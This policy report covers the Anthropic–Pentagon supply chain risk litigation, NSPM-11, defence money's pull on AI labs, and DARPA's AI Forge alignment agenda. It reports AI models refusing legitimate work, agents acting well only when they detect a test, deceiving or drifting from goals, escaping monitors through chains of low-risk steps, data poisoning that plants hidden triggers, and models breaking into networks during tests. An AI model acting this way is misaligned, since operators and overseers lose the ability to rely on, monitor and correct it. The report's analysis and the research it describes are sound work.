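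### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin's reading of section 3252 depended on its definition of a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. Congress passed the statute in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that it covers covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

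The department had also skipped steps. The statute requires the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but did not explain which measures he had considered in his six identical letters to the committees. Under the department's regulations, the Under Secretary for Intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

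Lin applied a three-part test to the free speech claim. A company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's talk of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", Michael's complaint about the press, and the timing, one day after Amodei's statement.

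The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government had argued elsewhere that Anthropic might secretly alter a model even after signing. If so, she reasoned, accepting the terms would not have spared the company the penalties, and the refusal alone could not explain them. She also held that the department had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond.

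Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked the constitutional authority. She also left the department free to choose another supplier, having already stated in her March order (Lin, 2026) that it need not use Anthropic's products and could change suppliers by lawful means. Her ruling protects a laboratory from being punished for its views but does not entitle it to keep the contract.

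### The appeals court's ruling

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the department's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation, two to one.

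The definition in FASCSA covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must involve bad intent, like the other verbs in the list. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed because the word doesn't always imply a bad motive. He held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Anthropic's later petition (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

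The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It found the evidence sufficient under that standard because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses a legitimate order in combat can get soldiers killed, even if its maker had good reasons for restricting it.

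The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no causal link between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have found the designation unlawful.

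The two courts worked from much the same facts, which the table sets side by side.

| Evidence | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refused some prompts at a health agency in 2025 | The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic resolved the problem | Claude might also refuse during an operation |
| Anthropic has no access to Claude once the department installs it | Nothing suggested that the company would sabotage a later version | Training and possible updates give it enough influence |
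| The department kept dealing with Anthropic after the designation | The stated fear of sabotage was a pretext | The dealings were limited |
| Anthropic had no chance to respond first | The department violated due process | The error was harmless, and war made the matter urgent |
| Hegseth acted after both a refusal and public criticism | The criticism was a substantial motive | The refusal was the reason |

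The statutory rulings can both be right, because Congress used different words in the two laws. The rulings on motive are harder to reconcile, but they concerned penalties of different breadth. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain the removal of Claude from military contracts, which was the part before the D.C. Circuit. Public criticism better explains why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every contractor's unrelated business, and why he and Trump announced the penalties on social media before anyone had assessed the risk, since the refusal explains neither.

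Critics worry about how far the Washington ruling reaches. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties told the court that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed out that the department still wanted Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber abilities. Defenders can answer that the ruling leaves every company free to decline the work, and that the Secretary must still make a reasonable case that a product could fail the military.

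### Where the dispute stands

About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". However, Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had not posted the exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the order broadly. According to an analysis on Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, the ban covers work on the contract but not necessarily a contractor's other business. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider boycott.

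On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, though a dissent and a conflicting ruling improve the odds. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by then. If it refuses, Anthropic can still turn to the Supreme Court.

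### What Trump's June memorandum adds

In NSPM-11, which he signed while both cases were pending, Trump told national security agencies to write two protections against suppliers into their practice.

The first is a contract clause against remote control. Agencies must ensure that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Because the clause covers capability, a supplier could not satisfy it by promising never to use an off switch. Claude Gov would probably have complied, because Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. Compliance is harder for a model that runs in its maker's cloud, because the maker can cut off access. It is unclear whether training a model to refuse certain requests counts as preventing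 its use.

The military has a good reason for the clause, since no force wants a company to be able to switch off its systems in a war. But the access that would let a supplier do that also lets it repair a dangerous fault. If a laboratory found after delivery that its model could be tricked into revealing secret plans, it would need the department to act. Contracts could require the supplier to report serious faults at once and the department to reply within a few days. That would leave the decision with the department and put the warning on record.

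The second is a rule that agency heads must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may do so for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience means the government no longer wants the contract and pays for work already done. Termination for default means it treats the supplier as having broken the contract and may demand the cost of a replacement. A default also damages the company's chances of winning other work.

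Crowell & Moring read the rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" should protect a supplier that objects once during negotiations, but the agency in the dispute decides what counts as a pattern. The policies in question also ban using AI for unlawful surveillance, so a laboratory that insisted on that ban could claim to be enforcing them. Under Lin's reasoning, an agency could end a contract over its terms but could not use the rule to punish a company for public criticism.

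### Four ways to set a limit

Anthropic set its two limits in a usage policy. A laboratory or advocate who wants such a limit to hold can put it in three other places.

| Where the limit is | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage policy | The supplier, by refusing to renew or by suing | The supplier can't see the use, and the department can buy elsewhere |
| Contract clause | Either party, in court if necessary | The department refuses the clause, interprets it narrowly or ends the contract |
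| Technical safeguard | Whoever controls the software | It blocks legitimate work, users get round it, or the department treats it as a supply chain risk |
| Statute | Congress, the courts and inspectors general | Congress doesn't pass it, or nobody outside learns of a breach |

Suppose the department wanted to use a model to search Americans' phone locations for people who had attended protests. A usage policy would forbid this, but the analysts would be working on a classified network, and the supplier would probably not learn of the search until the press reported it. A usage policy mainly affects customers who intend to obey it. It is still useful in a large organisation, where many officials follow written rules without anyone checking. It is also the easiest limit to lose, as Anthropic found.

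A contract clause binds the department as well as the supplier. If the department ran a search that the contract forbade, the supplier could sue, provided it found out and was willing to risk its other government work. The people whose phones were searched generally could not, because they did not sign the contract. Much depends on the clause's wording. A promise not to conduct "unlawful surveillance" adds nothing to the law, whereas a ban on searching Americans' location data without a warrant would apply even if a court had allowed the practice. Hegseth's January order leaves contracting officers little room to accept limits that go beyond the law.

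A technical safeguard is the only one of the four that can stop the search as it happens. Anthropic could train the model to refuse, or OpenAI's software could detect the request in its cloud. But when forbidden requests are rare, most refusals block legitimate ones. In an invented example, 100 of a million prompts seek a forbidden use, and a filter catches 95 of them but also wrongly blocks one in 200 legitimate prompts. It would block about 5,000 legitimate prompts, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. In an office each mistake wastes a minute, but during an air attack one could be fatal, a possibility that troubled Katsas.

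A safeguard that records instead of blocking avoids that danger. Claude Gov's monitoring tool already gave prompts a risk score without interfering. If the department's inspector general could read such scores, someone outside the chain of command could look into the protest search without any company having a veto. This review would come too late to stop a search, and it would work only if the inspector general had the staff and independence to follow up. A recording tool should also raise fewer legal problems for a supplier, since it does not limit what the model does for users.

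A statute takes the longest to enact but covers every supplier. The "any lawful use" clause makes such a law more effective. If Congress banned warrantless searches of Americans' location data, those searches would no longer be a lawful use, and every contract containing the clause would exclude them without renegotiation. No laboratory would lose business to rivals by refusing to allow them, because all would face the same rule. The department would also have little ground to complain, since its case against Anthropic was that elected officials should set the limits. The Senate committee's draft ban on autonomous weapons technology in nuclear launch decisions would work this way.

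Secrecy weakens statutes too. Intelligence agencies can break the law for years before a court or committee learns of it, and a plaintiff challenging a search must usually prove that it affected them personally. A reporting duty would help, and a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. But suppliers can report only what they can see, which may be very little on a classified network unless the law also requires the department to keep logs.

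## Estimating how far defence money moves AI developers

Anthropic gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million by refusing the "any lawful use" clause. A sum that size has less influence on a laboratory that earns more elsewhere, and Anthropic's other income grew so fast that this influence weakened within months.

### What $200 million amounts to

Each of the four 2025 agreements has a $200 million "ceiling" (CDAO, 2025), which is the most the department may spend. The department doesn't promise to spend any of it. Fast-growing companies usually state their income as a run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent short period, often a month, to a full year. The last column below spreads the ceiling over two years, the term of Anthropic's agreement and, since an extension, of OpenAI's.

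| Company and date | Run rate | Whole ceiling as a share | One year's part as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2025 | About $1 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, late May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 2% | 1% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | At most 1% | At most 0.5% |

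The first row exaggerates the pull of defence money, because Anthropic signed in July 2025, when it was already several times larger than in January. The figures for the end of 2025 and May 2026 come from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of rivals who report net of partners' shares. Even if the July 2026 run rate were halved, the contract ceiling would be only about 0.6% of it. Reuters reported that run rate from an unnamed source, but it fits the company's later accounts. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or the whole ceiling roughly every 26 hours.

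Profit may be a better measure than revenue for a company that spends almost everything it earns. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Even if the agreement had cost nothing to fulfil, its $25 million a quarter would have added less than 3% to that profit. The department would have to pay about $6.8 billion a year to supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

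### What the department has committed

A contract's ceiling can also be much larger than its obligation, the sum the government has legally committed to pay. Breaking Defense reported that the department obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI when it made the award in June 2025. The federal contracts database HigherGov listed the same total in a record last modified on 31 March 2026, although the contract's end date had moved to June 2027. The obligation is 1% of the ceiling and 0.02% of OpenAI's run rate at the time of the award.

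Public records probably miss some of the money, because AI developers also sell through cloud companies and other contractors. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court in March that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). That was under 2% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025. The company has since told investors that government agencies supply less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

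Larger awards may have followed in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), the department announced on 1 May that it had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, but it did not disclose the payments, and some companies had yet to sign formal contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the department had given "virtually no details". The 2025 budget law set aside a large sum for military AI and offensive cyber operations, so the percentages in the table could rise for companies that win that money.

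### The threat that outweighs the contract

The contracts were a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from department work were at risk. Across the whole business, he said, the government's actions could cost "multiple billions". He expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on the department. More than 100 corporate customers had asked what the designation meant for them. One financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million.

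Rao and Ramasamy gave evidence for a plaintiff that needed to show harm, and the following months look far less bleak than their evidence suggested. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). But Judge Lin had suspended most of the penalties by the end of March, so the growth doesn't show what the exclusion would have done had it stayed fully in force.

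A laboratory has to decide before it knows how a court will rule. Suppose its directors had estimated at the end of 2025 that refusing the department's terms carried a 10% chance of exclusion, which would cost the company $2 billion. The expected loss would be $200 million, equal to the contract's ceiling, and exclusion itself would cost more than a fifth of the company's run rate at that time. The 10% is invented, but the threat of exclusion can clearly change a decision that the contract alone could not.

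Even a company that sells nothing to the military depends on its standing with the government. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for every customer until officials relented. No public evidence ties that order to the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic cited both in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares, as examples of government action that could hurt its business. It also warned that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic has become more cautious about annoying officials.

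Companies differ greatly in their exposure to defence money. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told its investors that strong relations with government agencies are critical to its business, so a quarrel over Grok could put much more than Grok's revenue at risk. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud computing to the government.

### Access, rivals and investors

Classified work gives a laboratory benefits other than money. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four 2025 agreements provide for the laboratory and the department to share information with each other. A laboratory can learn of problems facing intelligence analysts that its competitors may not know about. According to a news report reposted by LexisNexis, corporate clients often take sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy. A company can forgo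 these benefits without endangering its business, so they are more likely to draw it into military work than to make it drop a safeguard it cares about.

The Pentagon can credibly threaten to exclude a developer because rivals can replace it. Until this spring Claude was the only model on the department's classified network, according to Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, and losing it was awkward for the military. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael as saying that about 90% of Claude's classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, and that relying on a single model was a mistake. A laboratory that refuses terms now has less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February, and its refusal is less likely to prevent the use it objects to.

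Investors have put less pressure on Anthropic than analysts predicted. Days after the designation, Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Fortune (2026) that it was a "nightmare situation". In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, and by mid-November they had ordered several times the number of shares on offer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Shareholders could not easily force a change of policy anyway, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors, a protection few other laboratories have.

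Commercial competition probably puts more pressure on safety than defence money does. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less careful competitors. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or over $13 billion, came from models less than six months old, so a safety test that delayed a new model by a month could cost far more in civilian sales than the Pentagon ever offered.

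### A request for fewer refusals

The clearest sign that the department has tried to change a model's behaviour is a contract document from early 2026 that describes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security uses, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the department removed it, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The matching passage in the agreement of 27 February, which extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, is completely blacked out.

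If OpenAI's account is right, a laboratory with about $2 million in recorded obligations turned down a military request about safeguards and still got the larger deal. But outsiders can't see what replaced the wording. Fewer refusals would not always be dangerous. An analyst studying a bomb needs answers that a chatbot should not give to the public, and a separate military version could provide them without weakening the public version's safeguards. Civilian users would be at risk if the laboratory trained one model for both groups or if the military version leaked.

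### What companies changed, and when

In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. The change came 17 months before the $200 million award, so revenue from that contract cannot explain it, though hope of future contracts might. OpenAI said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work suited its mission. It was already helping DARPA with cybersecurity tools. Competition is another possible explanation, since Anthropic had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023, according to the journalist Jack Poulson.

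Google's reversal went further. In 2018 it had promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, five months before its award. The timing fits a defence motive better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence work in late 2024 and Google was falling behind them. But the $200 million award was only about 0.06% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's stated reason was that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. President Trump had also taken office two weeks earlier, so it was a good time for any large company to look helpful to Washington.

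Anthropic's government policy made exceptions to its rules for national security users. The motive was plainly related to defence, but it need not have been profit. In its complaint against the department, Anthropic described serving government customers as consistent with its founding principles. Its later refusal to drop two limits, with far more than $200 million at stake, suggests that it meant this.

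OpenAI's classified deal has the most suggestive timing. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) notes that it came hours after Anthropic's exclusion. The opportunity to replace a rival must have mattered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles the company already held, including human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was doubtful, telling The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might know its limits were "fake", or might understand its contract differently from the department.

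None of these changes followed a large payment from the department. They fit better with companies seeking future business and good relations with the government, and partly with real conviction, which outsiders cannot measure.

### When staff object

Google's 2018 promises to limit its work on weapons began with a protest by its own employees. The company had a contract on Project Maven, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* uses as an example of tension between a company's personnel and its managers. About 4,000 people, nearly 5% of Alphabet's staff at the time, signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its limits on weapons, while Maven continued without the company.

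In late April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, arguing that it could be put to harmful uses without their knowledge. They were well under 1% of Google's workforce, which had more than doubled since 2018. The Pentagon named Google among its eight suppliers the same week.

Staff can still influence a developer's decisions where a few people are hard to replace. A laboratory could make up $100 million a year in lost defence revenue with a day or two of ordinary sales, but losing a leading research team might delay its next model by months. Staff have the most influence before a company signs a defence contract, and when they object together. Managers can easily absorb a dozen resignations spread over a year.

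### Whether military buyers reward care

Defence customers could also push laboratories towards safety. A commander has more to lose from an invented fact than a marketing department does, and a supplier that reduces such errors for the military would probably do so for everyone. Parts of the 2025 contracts point this way. According to The Intercept, they include a statement that laboratories can help the department understand the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise". Michael told CNBC that safeguards are "negotiable" with every company, so the department does not insist on models without any.

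Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that laboratories are fit for this role. She points to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests. A more practical difficulty is that buyers can reward a quality only by choosing suppliers for it. Holland & Knight expects Hegseth's orders to shift the choice towards frequent updates, observed performance and willingness to support unconstrained lawful use. "Observed performance" could include errors if someone counts them. When Michael compared the replacements for Claude in September, he said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster", but he did not say which model made the fewest mistakes.

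## Turning military demand for controllable AI into alignment research

The Pentagon can also pay for safety research directly. Its research and development budget for fiscal 2026 is $210 billion, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

The hopeful case for spending some of that money on alignment research is that commanders and researchers may want the same thing. An officer who gives a job to an AI agent needs it to follow orders, behave in the field as it did in training, and stop when she tells it to. Alignment researchers want to build systems that pursue the goals people intend, and to notice and correct the ones that don't. If these aims match, the department has a selfish reason to fund the research, and hospitals and banks could use the results too.

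### Trump's four definitions

In NSPM-11, Trump required every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House text defines all four terms, and each has a counterpart in alignment research.

| Quality | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Matching research problem | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system does what its users require, without failing, under given conditions | Estimating how often rare failures happen | Nobody can list every condition in advance |
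| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended conditions | Resisting attack, and behaving well in situations unlike the training data | In strange conditions, stopping may be safer than carrying on |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Giving a model the intended goals, and catching one that only appears to share them | The objectives may harm other people |
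| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it | Monitoring, and overseeing agents that work faster than people | Someone has to be willing to step in |

Trump ordered agencies to "prioritize" research on technologies that provide these qualities, but he set no funding amount or deadline. Most of the neighbouring orders had a deadline of 120 days. He placed the AI test range inside a plan for giving agencies more computing power, which was due on 3 September. A range could be very useful to alignment researchers, who could watch an agent work for days in a copy of a military network where its mistakes would hurt nobody. But if officials treat the range mainly as a computing project, it might have plenty of processors and few people to study what the agents do.

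Trump's definition of AI incident response could hide the failures that matter most to alignment researchers. It covers degraded performance and lost data, whether from malfunctions or attacks. If an agent breaks a rule to finish its job early, neither has obviously occurred, so a programme office might not record an incident.

### Where commanders and researchers want the same thing

The department's closest approach to a research plan for the four qualities is DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in the same month as Trump's order. *AI Forge* describes 15 research challenges for a programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, and a federal AI standards centre. Much of the list resembles the research agenda of an alignment laboratory. DARPA settled it after a January workshop with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of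 more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

Military demand and alignment research overlap most clearly on how AI behaves outside its training conditions. Alignment researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when a model learns a goal that fits its training but not the wider world. For example, an agent trained to route supply trucks in exercises where every road is safe may learn to keep trucks moving, when its designers wanted supplies to arrive. In a war, it could then send a convoy down a mined road without any software fault. DARPA describes such cases as failures of intent. It wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person when the stakes are high.

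DARPA also wants testers to probe agents for deception and "goal drift", and it warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass any DOT&E trial it recognized as a test. DARPA proposes to keep changing the tests and to disturb the environment while the agent works, so that testers see how it reacts instead of how it performs on a familiar exercise.

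DARPA's approach to oversight assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy. It wants sandboxes, enclosed environments that limit what the agent can touch, and automatic controls that can take away a tool or alter the model's internal signals when its behaviour goes wrong. It also accepts that people cannot approve every action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the reviews would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If only the riskiest 2% need approval, one person could review them in three hours and 20 minutes. This is safe only if the actions are sorted correctly, and an agent could do serious damage through a series of small steps that are each rated low-risk.

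Resistance to attack is the problem soldiers understand best. DARPA notes that a tiny number of manipulated files in a model's training data can plant a hidden fault that appears only in particular circumstances. For example, an enemy might make a vehicle detector ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof. A good method of finding such faults would also help civilian companies, which face the same danger from criminals.

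### When a refusal counts as a fault

These matches concern whether a system does what its operator wants, and they leave out the other people its actions affect. Suppose an officer asks a model to plan a strike on a fuel depot beside a clinic. A model that produces an effective plan is steerable under Trump's definition, which doesn't mention who sets the objectives or who might suffer from them. In his half of the assessment he wrote with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen reads the standard as "steerable to the commander's intent".

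NSPM-11 also requires AI to operate within the law, and the law of armed conflict protects medical buildings like the clinic. But that law leaves the commander to judge how much harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Two officers could lawfully reach different answers, and a steerable model would follow either officer's judgment.

If the model refused to plan the strike, an alignment researcher who cares about third parties might approve, but the department would treat the refusal as a fault. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that such refusals can make a supplier's product a security risk even if the supplier meant no harm, as Steptoe explains. Laboratories that want military customers therefore have a reason to train refusals out of their models, and a researcher whose method makes models refuse more often would have trouble finding a military user for it.

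A model that asks for confirmation is easier to agree on than one that refuses. The model could point out the clinic, estimate the damage and wait for the officer to confirm. That keeps the decision with the commander, as the department insists, and still gives her a chance to reconsider. It also fits DARPA's wish for models that stop and seek guidance. But an officer who receives too many such questions will start confirming without reading them, so researchers would need to measure how often people change their minds after a warning as well as how often the model gives one.

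Trump's definition of robustness could work against this. By his wording, a munition that keeps attacking well in terrain it never saw in testing is robust, while one that breaks off and asks for instructions may look like a failure. DARPA's agenda leans the same way in places. It holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it calls for research on making such systems secure. None of its listed challenges addresses whether some weapons should not learn in the field at all.

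### What the department is paying for

In an October release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, the department described AI Forge as a $40 million programme. That would pay for 26 projects at the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million each. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), an earlier request for information to universities, gave a range from $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, 129 universities and military academies had joined by August and no project had started. The government sponsors include CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, so a university can reach several offices through one application.

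In February DARPA also started CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by logical rules that people can check. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA thinks the usual method of attaching such rules to a finished language model gives weak assurance. The department is paying five universities $7.5 million over five years to develop the mathematics for a similar combination, and they will release their software as open source (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). That is $1.5 million a year, the same as a single AI Forge project, for five times as long. The longer award probably suits slow theoretical work better, since a team with a 12-month grant may spend the first three months hiring.

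The table compares these sums with the rest of the Department of War budget. Its last row comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

| Budget item | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | $336 million | $112 million |
| Three Army lines for AI and machine learning research | $68 million | None |
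| All basic research | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| All applied research | $7.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Advanced components and prototypes | $42.4 billion | $103.8 billion |
| Military-owned AI infrastructure | None | $4.2 billion |

The department wants to cut operational testing by $224 million, more than five times what it has announced for AI Forge. The budget lists amounts without reasons, so the department may have moved the Army's AI research into other lines. The prototype figure also covers missiles and aircraft as well as AI. Even so, the department plans to spend less on finding out how things work and much more on building them. Its request for autonomous drones alone is more than 1,300 times the size of AI Forge. By comparison, one biosecurity computing centre, part of a $1.5 billion commitment to AI for science, is due to receive $150 million in fiscal 2027, according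 to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*.

Congress may never approve some of the larger sums. All $4.2 billion for infrastructure and $60 billion of the prototype money depend on a separate reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Democrats will have little reason to pass Trump's version after they take over in January. Congress had passed neither the defence authorisation act nor the defence appropriations act for fiscal 2027 when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, so the smaller sums could change too.

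CDAO's spending is hard to track because the names of its budget items change. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes a budget line in which officials are merging the money for Responsible AI into a wider effort on AI assurance. A drop in Responsible AI funding would therefore not prove that CDAO was spending less on safety. A congressional office should ask for both amounts for the same years.

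### Whether to take the money

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared DARPA's call on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. It favours taking part and calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. The programme also offers universities access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which many would struggle to buy. In the first cycle, computing does not count against the $1.5 million, so even a modest grant could support experiments that a charity might not be able to afford.

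DARPA argues that private companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is only partly convincing, because companies that sell agents to banks already have a good reason to stop those agents from leaking data or obeying a stranger's instructions. The argument is stronger for problems that few civilian customers have, such as preventing an agent from carrying information between classified networks, or keeping a group of agents working after an enemy takes over one of them.

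Opponents can base their argument on the same goal of getting alignment research into military use. Dario Amodei refused to let Claude direct autonomous weapons because it was not reliable enough, so research that made it reliable would remove his stated objection. A researcher who thinks such weapons should not exist would be helping to build them by doing that research. DARPA is open about this purpose. On its web page for the programme, *AI Forge*, it hypothesises that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

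Opponents also worry about how the department would use the research. Horowitz asked whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out NSPM-11, and the same question applies to research. The department proposes to fund new testing methods while cutting the office that would apply them. It could cite a finished method as evidence that it takes safety seriously, without anyone using the method to delay a system.

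Secrecy is a fairly minor problem at the research stage. The first cycle's rules limit projects to fundamental research, which scientists normally publish, and call for a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. DARPA did ask universities whether they could handle classified work, though it may only have been surveying their capabilities. Secrecy is more likely to begin when the department tries a published method on its own agents, because the public would then not see how often the method worked.

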